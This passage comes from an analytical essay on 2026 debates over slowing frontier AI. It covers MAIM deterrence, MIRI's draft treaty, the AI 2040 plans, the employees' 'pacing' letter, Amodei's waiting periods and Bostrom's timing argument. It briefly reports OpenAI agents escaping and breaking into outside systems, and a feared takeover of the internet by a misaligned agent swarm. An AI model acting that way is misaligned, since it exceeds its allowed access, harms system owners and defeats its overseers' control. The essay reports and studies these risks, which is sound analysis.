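Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who created modern deep learning, then asked others to follow. On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter in Transformer, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved, until ChatGPT made that impossible. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September, he had already said that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic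 risks but described themselves as locked in a race to make them more powerful.

People who stay at the companies can reply that if everyone who cares about safety leaves, less careful staff will build the same systems. Employees also see models long before the public does. People took Hubinger's and Marks's words seriously because both still worked at Anthropic, and took the July statement on pacing seriously because more than a thousand current employees supported it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended continuing to build on technical grounds, saying that researchers will need more powerful AI to make its successors safe. He also favoured slowing down through voluntary steps and binding rules.

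The case for staying depends on a person's job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses someone who was making its models more capable, but when a safety researcher leaves, the models may get less scrutiny, unless the researcher can do similar work elsewhere, as Benton planned to at METR. If Anthropic keeps its promise to let outside evaluators see what employees see, safety researchers will lose less influence by leaving. Bengio's warning about motivated reasoning applies to both groups, since people with interesting work and valuable shares have strong incentives to believe they do more good by staying.

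### Doubts about the argument and doubts about the racers

The May 2025 post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing looks simple but has several separate premises. One is that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage over its rivals. Tegmark accepts that AGI would be that powerful, but denies that the winner would control it. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is trying to win. Grace doubts that racing is the best response even to a rival who is trying to win. New evidence could weaken each of these objections. A reliable way to align superintelligence would answer most of Tegmark's, and a Chinese Manhattan Project would answer most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's.

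Coxon and Benton distrust the companies that would hold the lead, as does anyone who thinks Camp A has captured the movement's money. They could accept every premise about China and still expect the leading company to keep going. Good intentions would not reassure them, because Coxon already grants that Anthropic's staff understand the danger. They would need to see a rule that requires the leader to slow down even when it would rather not, and outsiders with enough access to tell whether it has.

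## Deterrence and treaties as alternatives to a race

Some safety thinkers accept that the United States and China are rivals but want to stop either from winning a race to superintelligence. They propose threats of sabotage, or limits on AI, with each country able to verify that the other complies. Unlike a plan to hold a lead, these proposals do not depend on the leading country choosing to be careful.

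### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would not let such a programme succeed. Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. No state would try, because each would expect to be sabotaged. The three called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought the great powers were already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

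MAIM relies on fear and does not require a treaty or trust. A country that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless has a reason to act regardless of any agreement.

The punishment, however, is much milder than in nuclear deterrence. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, whereas one that makes a failed bid for superintelligence may lose only some data centres and months of work. Suppose success is worth *G*, a failed bid costs *L*, and rivals stop the bid with probability *q*. A bid then pays when

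(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gain from a successful bid is nine times the loss from a failed one. Rivals then need a better than 90 percent chance of stopping the bid to deter it. To stop it, they have to notice it in time, decide to act, and succeed. If each of these has a 90 percent chance, all three happen only 73 percent of the time, and the bid is still worth making. Sabotage therefore has to be almost certain to work if it is to deter the bid.

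A bid to build superintelligence is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary business. American companies are always training more powerful models for their customers, and they would use the same chips and staff for the bid. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and a Chinese intelligence agency would have to work this out without the company's help.

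It would then have to decide whether a doubling was enough to justify an attack. Countries that set the threshold low will attack commercial projects that threaten nobody, while those that wait until AI does all the research may have only weeks left to act. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the main danger is in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to misjudge one another. MAIM requires governments to make their most dangerous decisions in that period.

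An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the ability of nuclear powers to destroy each other. If he is right, a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion. It would then have less reason to risk a nuclear war to stop its rival, and the rival would have less reason to believe a threat to do so. But if AI could find and destroy submarines, as Amodei fears, the losing country might be unable to deter an invasion. Its threat would then be easier to believe, but each side would also be quicker to strike.

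MAIM also does not make anyone's AI safer. If neither country pulls clearly ahead, neither may have a reason to attack, and both could advance to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the effort. They would be the first members of the treaty's governing council and would press every other country to join, because the researchers expect a deal between those two alone to hold for only a couple of years before the next developer catches up.

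The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so no company could train another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so anyone who hid a handful of chips would gain little.

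The most contentious part of the proposed treaty is a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars. The reason for the ban is that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

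Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check what those people are doing. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new training method fits on a laptop and is much harder to detect than a large data centre, whose power supply is visible to satellites.

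Checking data centres looks more manageable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that this could be possible within a few years of serious effort. Countries would install special-purpose hardware in their data centres and build a facility that both sides trust, where computers could check sensitive data without revealing it. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that verifying totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of chips used for training, will not be enough.

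If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could disrupt its project, so the treaty ultimately depends on a threat much like MAIM's. Unlike under MAIM, everyone would know in advance where the limit was, and inspectors would be looking for violations. This would largely solve MAIM's problems with detection and thresholds, but attacking a nuclear power would still be nearly as dangerous.

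### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, because being several months ahead would no longer matter if both countries were held to a limit below what they have already reached. They also accept that the world would lose some benefits of better AI, that companies and financial markets would suffer, and that inspections could expose secrets.

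Supporters of a democratic lead would object to giving it up. MIRI replies that the lead adds very little safety. Aaron Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Scher said in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that racing ahead to beat China would leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. Either period would be negligible if alignment takes decades.

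They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They consider the present course worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon, because others will see the treaty as creating new surveillance powers to prevent something that may not happen.

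The treaty also leaves existing chips intact, so a country that openly withdrew could start a large training run quickly. If countries dismantled the chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would also lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips as a compromise between safety and political realism.

They also wanted governments to act before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as restrict training. AI's part in Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that such control had already become at least partly necessary by late 2026.

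### How a treaty ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found none that set out the conditions under which it would no longer be needed. Most of their termination provisions deal with countries that want to leave early.

Finke recommends that a treaty capping computing power last five years. A new organisation would spend those years working out the conditions for safely raising the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, and the member countries would have to accept them. If the countries could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

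A country could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because such clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and build defences the treaty prohibited. North Korea used another to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members still dispute whether it was entitled to.

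A fixed term makes the treaty easier for governments to sign, but companies that expect it to lapse can spend five years preparing to race. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk and still be too short.

Finke's agreement is also not really a pause, because it limits computing power but not research. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the cap after five years would achieve as much as one with 243 times the computing power at the start. Methods might improve more slowly in practice, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but the cap would need to be low enough to allow for the improvement.

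### The AI 2040 plans

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel to its *AI 2027*, in July 2026. The sequel's main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI keeps improving in the meantime, within a limit that both countries raise together. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, said development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

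Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that the other side could inspect. Private companies would still train and sell AI but would have to publish their research, which would let dozens of others catch up. In the mid-2030s both countries would stop at AI about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to align a superintelligence.

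The project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could therefore hide 30,000, which at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would pass MIRI's upper limit in a little over nine hours. Passing that limit is far short of building a superintelligence, though, and the project calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The danger from a secret project also depends on the legal AI it would have to overtake, which would improve every year under Plan A but not under MIRI's treaty.

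Open cheating is a separate problem, because a country could let its inspected data centres grow for years, then expel the inspectors and use all the chips at once. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's data centres. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. It shares MAIM's main weakness, which is that it deters a leader only if they believe the other side would attack.

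Alexander's biggest worry about going too slowly is that the deal might collapse before it achieves its purpose. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. He therefore wants the deal to succeed within a decade or two. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, but similarly thinks such an agreement would be unstable. It also thinks countries would be hard to persuade to accept it.

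Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Even so, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

Other critics doubt that either government would ever sign. A reader of the project's launch post argued that if American leaders believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make a deal with China, they would hardly leave it to private companies. The project acknowledges a great deal of uncertainty. Larsen (2026) asked in *Plan A* for equally detailed scenarios for competing plans, because a plan's difficulties are easy to miss until someone works through it year by year.

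### Talks before a lead

*AI 2040* also describes what the United States could do without a deal. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. In Plan C, it uses whatever lead it has to work on safety, much as Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed, and in Plan D it simply races. According to *AI 2040*, the winner of a race is unlikely to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily.

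It would therefore try for an agreement before relying on a lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to Amodei written for the project, Eli Lifland (2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S, for which Lifland links to MIRI's draft. The United States should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. It should then go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

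Aschenbrenner had wanted the United States to negotiate only once its victory was clear. Negotiating first, as Lifland proposes, is safer if China is willing to make a deal, but uses up more of the American lead if China is not. With a lead of nine months, the highest of the November 2026 estimates, six months of unsuccessful talks during a pause would leave three months for Plan B. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies slowed down too. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, the lost months would matter little, because nine months would not have been enough.

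### Trust, time and cheating

| | MAIM | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust needed | None, but good intelligence about rivals | Little where inspectors can check chips, more for the research ban | Little, because of mutual inspections and public research |
| Time to set up | None, if it already exists | A few years for full verification | 1–2 years for the verification technology |
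| How long it must last | As long as states might bid for dominance | Possibly decades | About a decade |
| If one side cheats secretly | Works only if rivals notice in time | Even a fairly small project could pull ahead of legal AI | Hidden chips need more than a decade to give a decisive advantage |
| If one side cheats openly | Sabotage, with a risk of war | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of data centres, with a risk of war |

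MAIM, MIRI's treaty and Plan A all ultimately depend on force, and differ mostly in how much warning countries get before using it. MAIM is the easiest to start but gives the least warning. MIRI's treaty suits someone who thinks alignment will take decades and that a ban on research could last that long. Plan A makes more sense to someone who expects any agreement to break down eventually and thinks AI about as clever as the best humans can safely help with alignment.

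The treaties looked less remote politically in 2026 than a year earlier. Scher and colleagues had written that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between the two leaders. As its title indicates, it also cautioned against expecting a slowdown.

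Time may be the bigger obstacle. Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the technology for inspecting data centres would take one to two years to develop. Even if the two governments had agreed in December 2026, they might not have been able to inspect each other's data centres before that AI existed. A pause would give engineers time to build the technology a treaty needs, which is the strongest practical reason for Lifland's proposal to pause first.

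## Proposals in 2026 to slow down without losing the lead

In the second half of 2026, several heads of AI companies wanted to slow down, but without a treaty that gave up the American lead. They called this *pacing*, meaning slowing capability gains without stopping them. It was an attempt to combine the older warning against haste with the newer wish to stay ahead of China. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and over the summer OpenAI's agents and, less severely, other companies' models had broken into outside systems.

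### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published by frontier lab employees on 28 July, asked only that Washington back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its reasoning, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was that competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

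By the end of its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Most came from four companies:

| Company | Signatures | Share of all signatures | Share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% (of DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – |

The shares of staff who signed, which Mowshowitz quotes, are based on a slightly later count and LinkedIn's figures for company sizes. A small minority of employees signed, but they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, also signed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing from the signatories.

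OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within a day. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement decent "by the standards of 2024". He thought the signatories' opening claim, that a good outcome is not guaranteed, was a strange way to describe a field in which some experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others put it above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the bridge would close immediately. He also doubted that better security and oversight, two things the signatories want time for, could restrain a superintelligence that was improving itself. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

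Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. "Pace" allowed people with incompatible aims to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed as Vie McCoy opposed stopping and hoped people would share the galaxy with many superintelligences. The number of signatures therefore measures employees' support for having the option to slow down, not for any particular slowdown.

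The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the signatories' claims. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought people understood much less about how much automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended some preparation. In *STATEMENT*, a press release of 4 August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) supported the employees and called for mandatory rules, which they had not requested.

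### Amodei's September plan

By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, no longer thought the need to slow down was far off. Robin Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had a shared set of safety standards.

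Amodei published a fuller plan on 12 September. OpenAI's escaped agents had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His first step was for each leading company to take in outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, and give them roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Without such evaluators, no company could trust another's promise to slow down. Bank regulators sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

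Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some agreements between rival companies legally risky, so Amodei wanted governments to help. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify their compliance. He did not insist on taking the steps in order.

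Amodei still thought the models of 2023 had been too weak to make a pause worthwhile. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but Amodei also wants time now for public deliberation, and the July signatories wanted time to build governance tools. Governments could have begun both in 2023, however weak the models were.

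Amodei made keeping the American lead a condition of slowing down, so democracies could slow down only by as much as they led. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agreed with US Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard objects that "lead" is too vague to use as a condition. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and an advantage matters only if the other side cannot counter it. If he is right, the number of months between the two countries' best models is a poor guide to how much the United States can safely slow down.

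Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should regulate itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. An agreed limit on the pace of development might suit the leading company by making it harder for rivals to overtake it. Amodei responded in November by proposing a law.

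### The waiting period

The November essay outlines rules that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both their release and their internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

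The newest idea is to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a model that builds its successor without human involvement or understanding would be dangerous, but companies already use AI for many harmless parts of their research, such as filtering data. He therefore proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

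Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. During the wait, its staff may still use a new model for safety and security research. According to Parekh, the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The release pause does not by itself slow Anthropic's research, because its staff can keep using unreleased models, but it may slow Chinese companies if they depend on copying what Anthropic sells.

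The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland gives median delays for two milestones, both of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures assume that companies keep applying the wait throughout the period when AI rapidly improves itself. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, it would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid much of it by making many small improvements. The exemption for safety research is another possible loophole, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both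 safer and more capable.

A simplified model shows why a waiting period costs little at first and more later. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of progress is proportional to the ability of the models doing it. Without a wait, that ability grows at a rate *r*. With a wait of *W* days, the research depends on models from *W* days ago, whose ability was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gW*), where *g* is the new growth rate. This gives

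*g* = *r* × exp(−*gW*)

Solving for *g* gives these doubling times:

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 129 days | 165 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 66 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 33 days |

When ability doubles every four months, a two-week-old model is almost as good as the newest one, so a two-week wait hardly matters, but the same wait halves the speed of progress when ability doubles every week. In practice, people still do part of the research, so the early effect is weaker than in the table. But a waiting period has the advantage of slowing progress most when it would otherwise be fastest. This fits the longer delays Lifland finds for the later milestone.

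Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime, so the training run will start later but use better methods.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He counts six more generations of models before AI escapes control, so the waits total 84 days. That is several times Lifland's estimate, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that nothing improves during each wait. He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what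 its competitors do, a position its supporters call SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it and Mowshowitz for it.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, whereas Amodei favours blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over such judgments. Regulators could count chips more easily than they could judge safety, but they would also have to know what each company was using its chips for.

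Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks that making them so small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Even the extra year or two that Amodei estimates would greatly reduce the risk is more than the lead allows. Parekh reports that Amodei himself puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 60-to-90-day wait could fit within that, but a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead, and a two-year delay would need the Chinese government's help.

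### Washington and Beijing

Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington soon dismissed the call to slow down as a hoax. Trump repeated on social media that week that winning was what mattered. Elliot Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

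On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

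Amodei welcomed the accord because it encouraged the whole industry to adopt measures similar to his embedded evaluators. It did much less to advance his second step, limits on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks earlier, Karpf had warned against letting the industry police itself.

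Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's essay as an attack. In it, he had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The state-backed Global Times said in an editorial that the real aim was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

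The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's freely available models. Both statements are accurate. Amodei can answer that rivals have often negotiated over weapons while continuing to compete, and that China has more reason to make a deal if it has fewer chips. But Chinese officials have to judge whether a deal would end the chip restrictions, and his plan keeps those restrictions in place during the talks.

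The two governments still took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents during a state visit to Washington in September, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack by the other. It would not slow either country down, but officials who report accidents to each other would learn what the other side considers dangerous, which negotiators would need to know before agreeing on limits.

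According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten the chip controls. Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, which may improve the prospects for a pacing law too. A bill would still ordinarily need the signature of a president who does not want to slow down.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's (2026) *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

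Such limits need a way to measure ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next in a text of *n* words, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*]

If a model gives the correct words in a two-word text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure has practical advantages for an agreement because it is a single number that outsiders can calculate for any company's model, using test text they choose.

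Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. DeepSeek's R1, for example, owed its advantage over V3 to such training. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

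The exchange shows how far the companies had moved since July, when their employees asked only for the tools to exist. Amodei's waiting period slows progress but never halts it, while a capability limit could stop a company for years if nobody found adequate safeguards. The capability limit protects better against misalignment but makes it harder to keep a lead, because Chinese companies could use those years to catch up.

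### Whether pacing can last

How long the United States can slow down depends on what China does. Suppose the American lead is nine months, and American companies progress at a fraction *u* of the current American speed while Chinese companies progress at a higher fraction *c*. The lead disappears after 9/(*c* − *u*) months, by which time the slowdown has delayed American AI by 9(1 − *u*)/(*c* − *u*) months.

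| American speed | Chinese speed | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 3/4 | 1 | 36 months | 9 months |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 36 months | 18 months |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Indefinitely | No fixed limit |

If China keeps going at full speed, the United States gains nine months whether it slows down a little or a lot. It then has to speed up again or fall behind, and under Amodei's condition it would speed up. By that time AI would be more capable than it is now and the two countries would be level. In the 2013 race model, a leader has the least room for caution when its rival is level with it. Such a slowdown postpones the race and may make its last stage worse, but it could still be worthwhile if researchers solved enough of the alignment problem in those nine months.

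The delay grows only if China slows down too. Export controls could force it to, and an agreement could persuade it to, but every new restriction makes it harder to get Beijing to agree. An agreement would also need a way to verify that both sides were complying, which would turn pacing into a treaty, though perhaps a looser one than MIRI's or Plan A.

China might also slow down without either. If its companies mostly follow American ones, by copying them or building on published results, they will slow down when the American companies do. The last row of the table would then describe the world fairly well, and pacing could last for years. The evidence that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers makes this plausible, but their recent ambition to build AI that trains itself counts against it, because a company whose AI does its own research no longer needs to follow anyone.

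Pacing has a more immediate weakness inside the United States, where companies are rarely more than a few months apart and one that waits 90 days alone could lose its place. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days is the right wait for every company, but Anthropic has tried only 14 days on its own. Embedded evaluators would make a longer voluntary wait easier to trust because they could see whether a competitor was using its newest model for research, though they could not stop it. Without a law, the most likely result is a series of short delays that barely set companies back and achieve little, which is closer to ordinary racing than the word "pacing" suggests.

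The United States could test China's response without losing much of its lead by adopting the longer wait and tracking the gap between the two countries' models. If American companies ran at three-quarters speed for four months while China ran at full speed, China would gain only one month. Nobody could detect that change yet, because the low and high ends of Amodei's own estimate of the lead are six months apart.

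## How many people changed their minds

A community's position can shift in three ways. People can change their minds, new people can arrive with different views, or a few influential people can become so prominent that others overlook the unchanged majority. Suppose 10 of 100 AI safety thinkers want democracies to lead in AI, and 150 newcomers then join, 60 of whom want the same. Support rises from 10 to 28 percent although nobody has changed their mind. If journalists and officials talk mostly to those 70 supporters, support will look higher still.

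### Bostrom on timing

Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to spread the warning of 2014, so a change in his view would matter. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it at once lengthens the average life when

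(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97 percent is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom finds that some delay is often worthwhile, though rarely as much as ten years. He would delay late, once developers have a nearly finished system to study, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could backfire by coming too early, pushing the work into the military, intensifying competition between states or becoming a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive if a front-runner uses up its lead on precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead, and puts any lead at a few months.

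In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. The label fits Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly, but not his advice about what to do after that. In his models, a two-year delay is modest, but it is more than twice as long as the highest November estimate of the American lead.

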